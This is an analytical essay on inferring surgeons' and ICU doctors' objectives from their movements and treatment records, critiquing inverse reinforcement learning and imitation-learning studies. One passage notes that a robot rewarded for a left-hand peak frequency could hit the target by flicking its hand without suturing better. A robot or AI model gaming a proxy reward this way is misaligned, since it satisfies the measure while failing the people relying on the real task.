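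A model using all 25 measurements reached an AUC of 0.888 when the researchers held out some operations and trained it on the others. But the training set then usually included other operations by the same surgeons, and a model can score well by recognising individual surgeons and having learned which of them are proctors. When Ueki and colleagues instead held out every operation by one surgeon at a time, the AUC fell to 0.571, not much better than guessing. They kept the data private because movement patterns could identify individual surgeons, which is consistent with this explanation.

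Left-hand peaks alone reached an AUC of 0.869 on unseen surgeons. Ueki and colleagues regard this as their best evidence for a general marker, because a single number leaves little room to memorise a person's style. That seems right, but the test was not fully independent, because they had picked the measurement out of 25 partly by how well it separated the groups in the full set of operations, including those by the surgeons they later held out. One non-proctor also performed 16 of the 30 non-proctor operations, so more than half of the pairs behind the AUC involve that person.

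Ueki and colleagues warn against treating more frequent peaks as evidence of a skilful rhythm. They think the peaks probably come from actions such as driving the needle, handling the thread and repositioning the hand, but coordinates alone cannot show which action produced which peak. Mechanical or inefficient movements could also produce repeated peaks.

### Smoother by one formula, jerkier by another

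Some of the cost functions that researchers have tried to fit to reaching movements penalise jerk, but the evidence on whether expert surgeons minimise it is mixed. Ueki and colleagues report that the proctors' movements were 44% smoother. Saito and colleagues, using the same make of robot, report that experienced surgeons had higher jerk in several exercises. They suggest that experienced surgeons deliberately speed up and slow down as the task demands.

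Much of the conflict comes from the formulas. Saito and colleagues divide the average squared jerk by the square of the distance travelled. Ueki and colleagues also bring in the duration T, with L for the distance:

√(½ × average of jerk² × T⁵ / L²)

A slow surgeon therefore gets a much worse score. Non-proctors took 1.49 times as long to do the stitching, which alone multiplies their score by 1.49^2.5, or 2.7. Their right hands travelled 1.33 times as far and had 0.86 times the average jerk, both of which lower the score. The result is 2.7 × 0.86 / 1.33, or about 1.74, which matches the ratio between the right-hand scores that Ueki and colleagues report. The proctors' right hands had higher average jerk, as in the other study, but scored as smoother because the proctors finished sooner.

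Neither study measured jerk well. Both used positions recorded once a second, and Ueki and colleagues say reliable jerk figures need 30 to 60 readings a second. They treat their own jerk figures as exploratory and base their main conclusions on the peaks, the duration and the variability of speed. An observer who took either study's jerk figure as a clue to what surgeons want could have concluded, depending on the formula, that they avoid jerk or that they make use of it.

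### What the patients gained

If the marker reflects something good surgeons aim for, we might expect their patients to benefit. Three months after surgery, 46% of the proctors' patients no longer needed pads for incontinence, compared with 23% of the others' (p = 0.058). By six months the figures were 59% and 53%. The proctors' patients lost less blood on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

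The left-hand peaks were almost exactly as frequent in operations on patients who were dry at three months as in operations on those who were not. Two other measurements of the left hand, how pronounced its speed peaks were and how much space it moved through, were related to blood loss after adjusting for the duration of the stitching. Each accounted for only about 4% of the variation, with p-values just under 0.05. Blood loss also depends on the patient's anatomy and on parts of the operation other than the stitching.

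Differences were larger between patients whose new join leaked and those whose join did not. But only five joins leaked, four of them after operations by proctors, who did most of the operations. Ueki and colleagues call the leak analysis exploratory and say that all the links with outcomes need confirmation.

### Why a marker is not an objective

A measurement can be a very good marker for telling two groups apart even if nobody cares about it. A surgeon might have frequent left-hand peaks because she likes to keep up a brisk rhythm, or because she wants to finish the stitches without wasting time and each stitch makes her left hand move.

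The second explanation fits the averages well. Proctors made roughly 240 left-hand peaks over the whole stage, and the others made roughly 320. Proctors seem to have needed fewer movements and left shorter gaps between them. After an adjustment for total time, the peaks still separated proctors from the others among unseen surgeons, with an AUC of 0.771, so they reflect more than speed. But they could easily reflect how an expert organises the work, without any separate aim.

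A marker also doesn't show whether a higher or lower value is better. One proctor's hands moved more in step with each other as the proctor got used to the robot, by 18.5% on the researchers' measure, and Ueki and colleagues count this as an improvement. But across all 98 operations, proctors' hands moved less in step than non-proctors' hands.

The difference matters when someone uses the marker as a target. Ueki and colleagues suggest 0.082 left-hand peaks per second as a preliminary benchmark that should be tested before use. A trainee on a simulator, or a robot whose reward function included this figure, could reach it by flicking the left hand between stitches, and so appear more expert without sewing any better.

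It is also uncertain whether surgeons can describe these habits. Saito and colleagues say that experienced surgeons perform many key techniques unconsciously, but they recorded movements and did not test what the surgeons knew. Teachers do talk about some uses of the wrist, such as turning it so that the needle enters the tissue at a right angle. However, the colonoscopy list, which came from long interviews, does not mention how far a wrist should bend or how often a hand should speed up. Experts seem to move differently in ways they do not usually mention, but the recordings give no good reason to think that they are trying to move this way.

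One test could be to have surgeons sew the same join with ordinary thread and with barbed thread. Barbed thread grips the tissue, so the left hand has less to do to keep the thread taut between stitches. If the peaks are a by-product of handling the thread, they should be rarer with barbed thread. A surgeon who wanted the rhythm itself would find other movements to keep it going, even if they slowed the stitching.

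## Recovering a reward function from surgeons' demonstrations

Speed peaks and wrist angles can distinguish experienced surgeons from beginners without showing what either group is trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer the aim from the movements. Li and Burdick (2017), in *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on people operating a surgical robot. They hoped the robot could automate routine steps such as tying knots and raise an alarm when an inexperienced surgeon did something unusual. A behavioural clone can supply the usual action, but a reward function would also show how much worse the unusual action was.

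Li and Burdick inferred the reward function because they thought it involved too many factors for anyone to write down. In the journal version, *Human motion analysis in medical robotics via high-dimensional inverse reinforcement learning* (2020), they state their assumption that an operator's skill is encoded in an "innate reward function", which the algorithm can recover from her movements.

It is a bold assumption that all of an operator's skill is in her reward function, because it implies that a beginner who makes a clumsy stitch wanted a clumsy stitch. Presumably she wants a neat one, as an expert does, but is worse at making it.

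### Eight operators and 38 numbers

The recordings came from JIGSAWS, a public dataset that Johns Hopkins University made with a da Vinci surgical robot. *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) describes three exercises that each operator did five times on bench models. In suturing, they passed a needle through artificial tissue four times, each time from a dot on one side of a cut to the matching dot on the other. In needle passing, they took a needle through small metal hoops. In knot tying, they tied thread around a flexible tube.

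*Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) lists only eight operators: four novices with less than 10 hours on surgical robots, two intermediates with 10 to 100 hours, and two experts with more than 100. Some files were corrupted, which left 39 runs of suturing, 28 of needle passing and 36 of knot tying.

Li and Burdick described the state at each moment with 38 numbers for the positions and velocities of the robot's arms (the dataset has 19 per arm). An action was a change in the arms' acceleration. Accelerations vary continuously, so they grouped similar ones into 10,000 clusters and treated each cluster as one action. They then used the laws of motion to calculate the next state.

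The experts' ten suturing runs averaged 101 seconds, and the robot took 30 readings a second. That gives about 30,000 readings, or only three for each possible action. Hardly any exact combination of 38 numbers will have occurred twice.

The 38 numbers also describe only the robot, not the needle, the thread or the dots, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the needle came out in the right place. The position of the arms might have served as a substitute, but Hendricks and colleagues point out that the working area was not in the same place in every run.

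### Learning the reward by subtraction

Most methods for inferring a reward adjust it step by step, as in the reaching studies, and must recompute the best behaviour after every adjustment. This takes too long with 38 continuous numbers.

Li and Burdick avoid this by having a neural network learn a single function,

f(s) = r(s) + γV(s)

where r(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most the operator can expect from the next state onwards. The best action is the one that leads to the highest f, so

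V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

Once the network has learned f, subtraction gives the reward:

r(s) = f(s) − γV(s)

Li and Burdick train the network using the noisy-rational model, with the average f of the next state as the value of an action. They adjust the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This requires looking one step ahead for each of the 10,000 actions at every recorded state, but it doesn't require planning a whole operation.

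Suppose an operator about to push a needle into tissue can hold it square to the surface or at a slant, and holds it square 88% of the time. If β is 1, f must be 2 higher for the square needle, for example 5 for square and 3 for slanted. She has no further choices to make after this one. A square needle comes out cleanly, and a slanted one tears the tissue. Let γ be 0.5.

Two networks that predict exactly the same choices can imply different rewards. One might give both outcomes an f of 4. Subtraction then gives the square needle a reward of 5 − 2 = 3 and the slanted needle 3 − 2 = 1, so she appears to like holding the needle square for its own sake. The other might give the clean exit an f of 6 and the tear 2. Both angles then have a reward of 2, so she appears to care only about the tear.

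Li and Burdick acknowledge that f is not unique, but say that every version gives the same rewards for the recorded states and actions once training converges. The needle example shows that this is not always true. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed for this reason.

### What the expert model predicted

Li and Burdick first tested the method in a simulation where they knew the reward. An agent moved around a four-dimensional grid of 10,000 states, where scattered objects gave off positive or negative rewards that faded with distance. The method recovered a reward from 200,000 short runs, and the correlation between this reward and the true one rose as they made the network larger.

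Inferring the reward was much easier in the simulation than it would be in surgery. The runs contained about two million steps, or 200 for each state. The algorithm also received the agent's distance from every rewarding object, which is exactly what the reward depended on. Nobody knows what the corresponding measurements would be for a surgeon.

For the surgical test, Li and Burdick trained the model on both experts and measured how well it predicted the actions of the other six operators. In all three exercises, its error was lower for the intermediates than for the novices. They conclude that the method can tell experienced operators from inexperienced ones and is therefore suitable for evaluating them.

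The result suggests that the intermediates behaved more like the experts, at least in what the model measured. But it is not evidence for the reward, because the predictions depend only on f. The reward comes from the subtraction afterwards, and in the needle example two quite different rewards were consistent with the same predictions. Any f also gives some reward under which the behaviour it describes is the best, so no recording could have shown that the operators lacked an innate reward function.

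Li and Burdick do not describe what the recovered reward favours. They also do not compare it with a simpler candidate, such as moving the instruments as little as possible, or use it to predict what the operators would do in a changed task. A behavioural clone trained on the experts might have predicted the intermediates better than the novices too. According to Hendricks and colleagues, programs that infer no reward have sorted JIGSAWS operators into the three experience groups with about 100% accuracy. (Those programs had usually trained on other runs by the same people, so they may have learned to recognise individuals.)

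The model was also trained on demonstrations by both experts, so the test does not show how well it would predict an expert outside the training data. It may have learned the habits of these two people. Lefor and colleagues found that the two experts made about 15 separate left-hand movements in a suturing run, compared with 40 for the novices and 63 for the intermediates, so by that measure the novices were closer to the experts than the intermediates were. The novices might also have been harder to predict because they hesitated more, regardless of their aims.

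### Experts with the lowest ratings

"Expert" in JIGSAWS refers to hours of practice. A surgeon also watched videos of the runs, without knowing who was operating, and rated each one from 6 to 30. The average ratings often don't match the labels:

| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 17.5 | 25.1 | 16.3 |
| Needle passing | 16.0 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Knot tying | 10.7 | 17.1 | 17.7 |

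The intermediates' lead in suturing is statistically significant, but none of the differences in needle passing are. Hendricks and colleagues suggest several explanations. The operators were not allowed to move the camera, which may have hampered the experienced ones most. The exercises may be too unlike surgery, and the single rater may not have been used to judging such exercises.

If the ratings are right, Li and Burdick's suturing model learned from people who sutured no better than the novices. Its reward might accurately describe what those two people were doing and still be a poor guide for a trainee. This matters because *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond*, which describes a simulated benchmark for keyhole surgery on joints, proposes using a reward inferred from demonstrations to evaluate and guide trainees.

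A better check is possible when researchers know what people were trying to do. In *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017), patients moved in directions the researchers specified, with and without electrical stimulation through the skin. The researchers could therefore work out an ideal reward for each instruction and correlate it with the recovered reward. In a similar study, researchers could tell some surgeons to be quick and others to be gentle, then see whether the recovered rewards differed as expected. That would validate the method for stated aims, which seems a sensible first step.

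### Short path or light touch

Suppose a surgeon is closing a wound and can take the needle through both edges in one pass, or through each edge separately, taking a fresh grip in between. The observer has two candidate rewards. One favours moving the instruments as little as possible, and the other favours keeping the highest force on the tissue as low as possible. The numbers here are invented:

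| | Instrument path | Highest force, firm tissue | Highest force, fragile tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 60 mm | 1.0 newtons | 0.8 newtons |
| Two passes | 90 mm | 1.2 newtons | 0.5 newtons |

A single pass is gentle on firm edges because they stay in place, and the fresh grip only adds a tug. Fragile edges give way, so a single pass drags one towards the other.

On firm tissue, the short-path reward and the low-force reward both favour one pass. The observer could record a thousand stitches there without learning which reward the surgeon has, and a model based on either would predict her next stitch equally well. On fragile tissue, the short-path reward still favours one pass but the low-force reward favours two, so the observer would learn more from a few stitches there than from the thousand on firm tissue.

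If the surgeon switches to two passes on fragile tissue, she cannot care only about a short path. But she may be following a rule her teacher gave her for such tissue. To find out, the observer could watch her operate on fragile tissue that someone has already pinned in place, where one pass is also gentle. She should return to one pass once she has felt the difference if she wants to limit the force, but keep making two if she is following the rule.

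Most surgeons could probably say that they try to be gentle, but not how much extra movement they will accept for how much less force. The observer can estimate that. Suppose the surgeon's total cost is

path + w × force

with w in millimetres per newton. On the fragile tissue, two passes add 30 mm and save 0.3 newtons, so choosing them means that w is at least 100. If she makes one pass on slightly tougher tissue, where the extra 30 mm would save only 0.1 newtons, w is at most 300. With more kinds of tissue, the observer could narrow the range further.

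JIGSAWS can't support this kind of test. As *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* notes, the operators all worked in a standard setting and followed a fixed sequence of steps, so their instruments were in similar positions and moved in similar directions. Larger collections now exist, and *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) uses a public release that includes recordings of 99 gallbladder removals in human patients with the Versius robot. Gallbladders vary between patients, so the surgeons will have had to adapt. But the data described in the paper are the positions of the surgeon's hand controllers and signals such as grip and clutch, so an observer interested in force would have to estimate it some other way.

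### Choosing from a list of aims

Three years before Li and Burdick's preprint, Calinon, Bruno and colleagues took a different approach in *Human-robot skills transfer interfaces for a flexible surgical robot* (2014). They started with more candidate objectives than they expected to need and had the robot learn which ones mattered in each phase of the task or each situation. The robot then used those objectives to refine its own technique. They tested this in simulation on a cutting task for a soft, flexible robot, using demonstrations from a person guiding a different robot arm by hand.

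Letting the objectives change with the phase seems right for surgery. A surgeon might want speed while bringing an instrument to the tissue and steadiness once it starts to cut. A single set of weights for the whole task would average the two and describe neither phase well.

This kind of result is also easier to interpret than Li and Burdick's network, because each candidate has a meaning from the start. If low force turns out to explain the cutting phase, someone can ask the surgeon about it. The method could reveal an aim that she never mentioned or was unaware of, but only if the researchers had listed it as a candidate. If they hadn't, the method would probably select another candidate that correlated with it.

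### Judging imperfect attempts

Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, use judgements of which of two attempts is better to learn a reward function. In electrocautery, a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with heat from an electric current. Karimi and colleagues model this as moving the instrument's tip to the points where two pieces of tissue are joined.

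A neural network computes a reward for each moment of an attempt, and these rewards add up to the attempt's total. The algorithm fits the network to the judgements using the noisy-rational model, with whole attempts as the options. The robot then learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can.

Suppose three attempts stop 6, 4 and 2 mm short of the join, and the judge prefers the closer ones. A clone that averaged them would stop about 4 mm short. The judge's preferences fit a reward that rises as the tip gets closer, so a robot that maximises it will try to get closer than any of the demonstrations. It can therefore avoid errors that every run shares. But these three attempts aren't enough to infer where the robot should stop. The judge would also have to see one that went too far.

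In the simulated tests, a program rather than a surgeon generated random attempts and ranked them. It used a reward that Karimi and colleagues had written, which was higher when the tip was closer to a join. The learning algorithm received the rankings but not the reward. In one task, the robot had to reach two visible targets in any order. In the other, it had to infer where a flap of tissue was attached from how the flap changed shape when lifted. The learned reward improved performance by 64% and 45% over pure imitation, which was likely to do poorly because it copied random movements. In a trial on real beef muscle, the robot succeeded in five of seven attempts.

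The approach suits an aim that a surgeon senses but can't put into words, because she only has to say which attempt she prefers. It would miss an aim that affects how she operates but not which attempts she prefers. The recovered reward also reflects the preferences of whoever does the judging. Karimi and colleagues cite evidence that untrained people can assess surgical skill quickly and accurately from recordings, which would make judgements easy to collect. But an untrained judge can respond only to what the recording shows, and the surgeon may have been attending to something that isn't visible there.

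### When the test rewards resemblance

A direct comparison of imitation and reward learning on surgical videos came out in favour of imitation. Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025), in *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, used 50 videos of gallbladder removals, 40 for training and ten for testing. Labels for each second name the instruments in use, what each is doing and to what, with 100 possible combinations. The programs had to recognise the current actions and predict later ones. The scores are mean average precision, for which 100% is perfect:

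| | Current action | 10 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone (DARIL) | 34.6% | 29.2% |
| With inverse reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 28.1% |
| With reinforcement learning on video | 33.2% | 15.9% |
| With reinforcement learning in a learned simulation | 33.1% | 3.1% |

Only the second row involves an inferred reward. Boels and colleagues generated actions that differed from the surgeons', trained a reward function to score the surgeons' actions above the generated ones, and used that function to adjust the imitation program. The other two versions were rewarded for matching the surgeons' recorded actions.

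The inferred reward lowered the score by about one percentage point, a small difference on ten videos. The test counts every departure from the recording as an error, so the lower score doesn't show that the surgeons had no objective worth inferring. Suppose a surgeon wants a clearer view and could get it by sucking away fluid or by pulling the gallbladder aside. If she pulls, a program that has correctly inferred her aim but predicts suction gets no credit. Boels and colleagues make the same point about their test and suggest that measures based on patient outcomes might favour reinforcement learning.

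Training a controller on the recovered reward would be more informative. *DINO-CVA* (2025) describes earlier research that used a reward inferred from experts to train a controller for removing blood clots through a catheter. If the reward were badly wrong, the controller would probably perform badly. Its success would not show whether the experts themselves were pursuing that reward.

### The gallbladder robot

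The best-known recent surgical robot that learned from demonstrations does not infer a reward function. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it to do part of a gallbladder removal, and it succeeded without human help on all eight test gallbladders. These came from pigs, were outside the body, and had not been used in training. The result is impressive, but a robot with a true success rate of 70% would succeed on all eight about 6% of the time.

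The robot has two levels, both trained by imitation. The upper level uses camera images to choose an instruction in ordinary language, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower level turns the instruction into movements.

The work covers clipping and cutting the tubes. The training recordings, now public as *ImitateCholec*, contain more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders, divided into 17 tasks. They last about 20 hours in total, an average of about four seconds each.

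The demonstrators deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover, so that small errors would not grow as they had with the early behavioural clones. In videos on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once, and the upper level corrects it so that it clips only one. Anyone inferring a reward from the demonstrations would need to know which mistakes were deliberate, or they might conclude that the demonstrator sometimes wanted to miss.

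If the demonstrators always kept the clips a little away from a certain structure without saying so, the robot would probably do the same. That would be enough for many of a hospital's purposes. But nothing in the robot represents the reason for the gap. If unusual anatomy left too little room, the robot could weigh the gap against a secure clip only by resemblance to cases in its training. Nobody could determine from the robot how important the gap was, either. The only explicit aims are the named tasks, which the researchers chose.

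*Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) trained robots by imitation to pick up pegs, tie knots and dissect a gallbladder outside the body, using about 200 demonstrations for each task. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated robots that help a surgeon with the suture during open operations. *SutureBot* (2025) describes suturing from start to finish as an unsolved problem for autonomous robots and notes that the clipping and cutting in SRT-H take much less dexterity.

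*AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) keeps the demonstrations but tries to put their purpose into words. The task is surgical debridement, the removal of unwanted fragments from a wound, practised here on fragments stuck in gel. Software cuts the recordings into short clips, and a vision-language model describes what happens in each. An AI agent then groups similar clips into named skills and writes down what must be true before and after each skill.

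The conditions that hold after a skill is performed are a reasonable guess at its purpose, and they may include things the demonstrator never thought to mention. As with the box-packing rules, they can also include by-products, such as a gripper that always ends up on the left after lifting a fragment.

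## Intensive-care doctors who saw what the record leaves out

Intensive-care units record vital signs, test results and treatments around the clock, which produces a huge number of unintended demonstrations. The patient's measurements are the states and the treatments are the actions. An observer can infer a reward function from these records to try to learn how doctors weigh, for example, higher blood pressure against the side effects of the drug that raises it. But the observer has only the records, while the doctor also saw the patient. If a treatment looks odd, the doctor may have had an aim she never stated, or she may have known something about the patient that nobody recorded.

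### Seven weights for ventilator patients

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give until then. Guidelines list the conditions a patient should meet first, but doctors mostly rely on personal experience to decide which conditions matter more. Yu and colleagues used 707 admissions from a public database of a Boston hospital's patients. They wrote a reward with seven parts and used an algorithm based on the noisy-rational model to search for the weights that best explained what the doctors did.

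The largest weights were 0.28 for the cost of each extra hour on the ventilator and 0.26 for keeping heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within a safe range. Successfully removing the ventilator got 0.18, and no other part got more than 0.12. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to time on the ventilator. (Their printed formula adds the ventilator term instead of subtracting it, which would make extra hours a benefit, but they describe it as a cost.)

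On 141 admissions held back for testing, a policy based on these weights matched the doctors' combination of ventilation and sedation 53.9% of the time. A policy that weighted all seven parts equally matched it 53.5% of the time. Three sets of random weights did much worse, at 14% to 24%. The records are therefore evidence against some priorities, but they give almost no reason to prefer the reported weights to equal ones.

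Yu and colleagues had first tried a different algorithm, which never settled on a policy. They blamed parts of the reward that depended on how long patients stayed and how often they went on and off the ventilator. Both depended partly on the patient's personal situation and how short of space the unit was. A doctor may stop ventilation early to free a bed for someone sicker, but the record won't include that reason.

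### A quarter of the decisions

Benac and colleagues illustrate the effect of such gaps with a simple example involving two treatments, A and B. Doctors give A to every patient with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and B to everyone else. Nobody makes a mistake, but the database omits blood pressure.

Suppose the database has 1,000 patients who all look alike to the observer, and doctors gave A to 250 of them and B to 750. Standard IRL assigns B a higher reward and treats the 250 choices of A as mistakes. With β = 1, B's reward must be 1.1 higher than A's for doctors to choose B 75% of the time. A program that acted on this reward would recommend B for everyone, including the 250 patients who needed A.

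The record fits other accounts just as well:

| Patients who need A | Decisions that are mistakes | Patients who get A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 18.75% | 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% |

In the middle row, 90% of the patients who need A get it, along with 10% of the others, so 25% of all patients again get A. The next patient has a 25% chance of getting A in every row, so observing more patients would not help the observer choose between the rows. Benac and colleagues point out that the choice depends on whether the observer trusts the record or the doctors more, and they trust the doctors more.

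Seeing several decisions about each patient would help show why doctors chose A. If doctors chose it through random error a quarter of the time, only about 0.4% of patients would get A four times in a row. If A went to patients whose blood pressure stayed low, 25% would. But a patient whose doctor always prefers A would also get it four times in a row, whatever the patient's blood pressure.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a gap in intensive-care records. Guidelines for septic shock, a severe reaction to infection, recommend keeping blood pressure up with drugs called vasopressors. In practice, doctors often stop these drugs because the patient has moved to comfort care. Intensive-care databases record blood pressure but have no label for this change in care. Someone reading the records would see a doctor withdraw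 the drug from a patient who still needed it, and might infer that she had made a mistake or cared little about blood pressure.

For that patient, she may have stopped caring about blood pressure, because the aim was now to keep him comfortable. The missing fact is about the objective, so hidden information and hidden objectives are not always separate explanations. But it would be wrong to average this aim into the reward for patients the doctors were trying to save.

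### The smallest adjustment that explains each patient

Benac and colleagues propose a method with two phases. The first uses ordinary IRL to fit a single reward function for all patients to the recorded data. The second freezes that reward and looks for the smallest patient-specific adjustments that make the doctors' actions look near-optimal. If the shared reward could still change, it might absorb some of what the adjustments are supposed to measure.

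The adjusted reward for patient n is

shared reward + Σₖ (closeness to situation k) × zₙₖₐ

Here k indexes a set of typical situations, such as low blood pressure with a fast heartbeat, and a is the treatment. Each z raises or lowers the reward for one treatment in one kind of situation, and its effect fades as the patient's condition moves away from that situation. A penalty on large adjustments keeps most of them close to zero. The policy the algorithm would follow without adjustments must also stay close to the one from the first phase, so any improvement in fit must come from the adjustments.

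In the example with two treatments, the shared reward makes B worth 1.1 more than A. Suppose the observer wants the model to give every actual decision a probability of 95%, which requires a gap of 2.9 in favor of the treatment given. For a patient who got B, the adjustments must widen the gap by 1.8. For a patient who got A, they must shift it from 1.1 in favor of B to 2.9 in favor of A, a change of 4.0. The average change over all 1,000 patients is about 2.4.

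The average size of these adjustments measures how much the reward has to change for each patient to make the doctors look like near-perfect decision-makers. If the doctors really are near-perfect, it indicates how much relevant information the record lacks. The adjustments can show where the missing information mattered and which patients seem to form a group, but they can't identify what the doctor saw. An adjustment in favour of A looks the same whether the doctor saw low blood pressure, frailty or an allergy note.

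### What the adjustments found

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation. An agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right depending on a fact hidden from the observer. Two harder versions add a second fork, where the turn depends on the same hidden fact in one version and on a separate hidden fact in the other.

They also used a simulator of brain-tumour treatment, with a decision about chemotherapy every month for up to 30 months, and hid different measurements from the observer. Finally, they turned to 1,684 real intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour the doctors could give a vasopressor, fluid, both or neither. The accuracy figures show how often the model chose the same action as the demonstrator. For navigation, they cover only the places where the path forks:

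| What the observer sees | Accuracy, shared reward | Accuracy, with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Navigation: position only** | | | |
| One fork | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two forks, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two forks, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| **Tumour simulator** | | | |
| All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Two measurements and the month | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
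| The month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| **Intensive care** | | | |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes change as they should. A second fork doesn't increase the size when the same hidden fact determines both turns, but a second hidden fact more than doubles it. The adjustments also sorted the simulated paths into the right number of groups, two or four. In intensive care, adding measurements that carry little information about treatment barely changed the size, while adding the rest cut it by more than half.

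The gains in accuracy are much weaker evidence, because the algorithm chose each patient's adjustments after seeing that patient's treatments. In intensive care, it could adjust 120 numbers per stay, one for each combination of 30 situations and four treatments, while the average stay contained only about 60 decisions. The penalty favors using fewer of them, but if allowed enough adjustments, the algorithm could match any sequence of treatments. Benac and colleagues note that earlier methods matched only 50% to 60% of actions on the same task. Those methods did not have a separate set of adjustments for every patient.

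The sizes are also hard to compare between tasks, because they depend on the scale of the rewards and the number of situations and treatments. The 5.63 that remains when the observer sees every recorded measurement doesn't mean intensive-care records lack ten times as much information as the fullest version of the tumour simulator. It also doesn't show how much of the 5.63 comes from missing information.

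### If the doctors were wrong

Any conclusion drawn from that remainder depends on the assumption that the doctors were near-optimal. In the example, the average size is 2.4 for every row of the table, because the calculation uses only the treatments, which are the same in each row. In the first row, no patient needed A and a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, so the method would count the doctors' errors as missing data.

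The simulations couldn't expose this problem because their demonstrators were experts by design. Benac and colleagues hid information from the observer but did not add mistakes to the demonstrations. Scattered slips would probably need many separate adjustments, but a consistent error might need only one, because an adjustment counts once per patient however many decisions it explains. So the method may be most misleading when a doctor makes the same mistake every hour.

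Some of the same researchers had earlier tried the opposite assumption on the same database. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) treated departures from what most doctors do as errors. They inferred a reward from all the patients, scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of the best action under that reward, discarded the worst-scoring half, and inferred the reward again. Applied to the two treatments, this procedure would discard all 250 patients who got A, so in the second round doctors would appear to always choose B.

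Bovenzi and colleagues found no relationship between discarding treatments and death in hospital, either for low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or for sepsis (p = 0.51). One might expect more deaths if the discarded treatments were mistakes, but a treatment can do harm without killing anyone, so the result doesn't show that the doctors were right. Even if more of those patients had died, the treatments might not have been mistakes, because doctors may give unusual treatments to patients who are sicker in ways the record doesn't show.

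The choice of assumption can greatly affect the conclusions. The inferred reward implied that Black patients with low blood pressure would gain slightly more from the consensus treatment than White patients (p = 0.026), which Bovenzi and colleagues take as a sign of unequal care. An observer who assumed that the doctors were near-optimal would attribute their departures from that treatment to unrecorded facts about the patients, and the analysis would no longer show the inequality. It seems unwise to let an assumption decide whether care was unequal.

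### Acting well on a false belief

A doctor can also have the right aim and all the relevant facts about the patient, but be wrong about what the treatment does. Suppose a doctor wants to raise a patient's blood pressure from 55 to 65. She believes each unit of a drug adds 5 points, so she gives two units. Each unit actually adds only 2.5, and the pressure reaches 60. An observer who knows the true effect and assumes she does too will conclude that she was aiming for 60, perhaps to limit side effects.

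Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator knows how her actions change the world, written P(s′ | s, a). Reddy and colleagues instead model how she believes her actions change the world, and look for the beliefs that make those actions most probable. They first need to observe her on tasks where they already know the reward. They can then use the inferred beliefs to work out what she wants on other tasks.

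They tested this on a simulated user whose buttons were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move her down. Standard IRL, which assumed she knew what the buttons did, inferred the wrong rewards. When given the inferred beliefs, the same algorithm recovered the rewards accurately. An algorithm for learning the beliefs and rewards together, without tasks whose reward was known, did much worse.

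Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly, so Reddy and colleagues built an assistant on that basis. It worked out where each player expected to go next and chose the action that would take the craft there. Players landed successfully much more often with the assistant, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

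The players may not have known that they were wrong. Even without help, they leaned slightly towards agreeing that they intuitively understood the game's physics (4.58 out of 7). But slow reactions could produce the same pattern as a false belief. Someone who understood gravity perfectly but couldn't press the buttons fast enough would also do better in a slower game. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would have helped either kind of player, so the improvement doesn't show whether the players misunderstood the physics or lacked the skill to keep up.

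### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct remedy for missing information is to record more. If the database in the example included blood pressure, the observer could see whether A went to all the patients with low blood pressure and nobody else, or to a quarter of each group. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses clinical notes to learn objectives for treating sepsis. Notes might mention a move to comfort care or a family's wishes, which database columns leave out, but they can't include what a doctor noticed and never wrote down.

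Recording which doctor made each decision would also help. If the rota assigns patients more or less at random and every doctor gives A to about 25% of them, the doctors are probably responding to the patients, or all making mistakes equally often. If a quarter of the doctors give A to everyone, the doctors differ in their aims, beliefs or habits.

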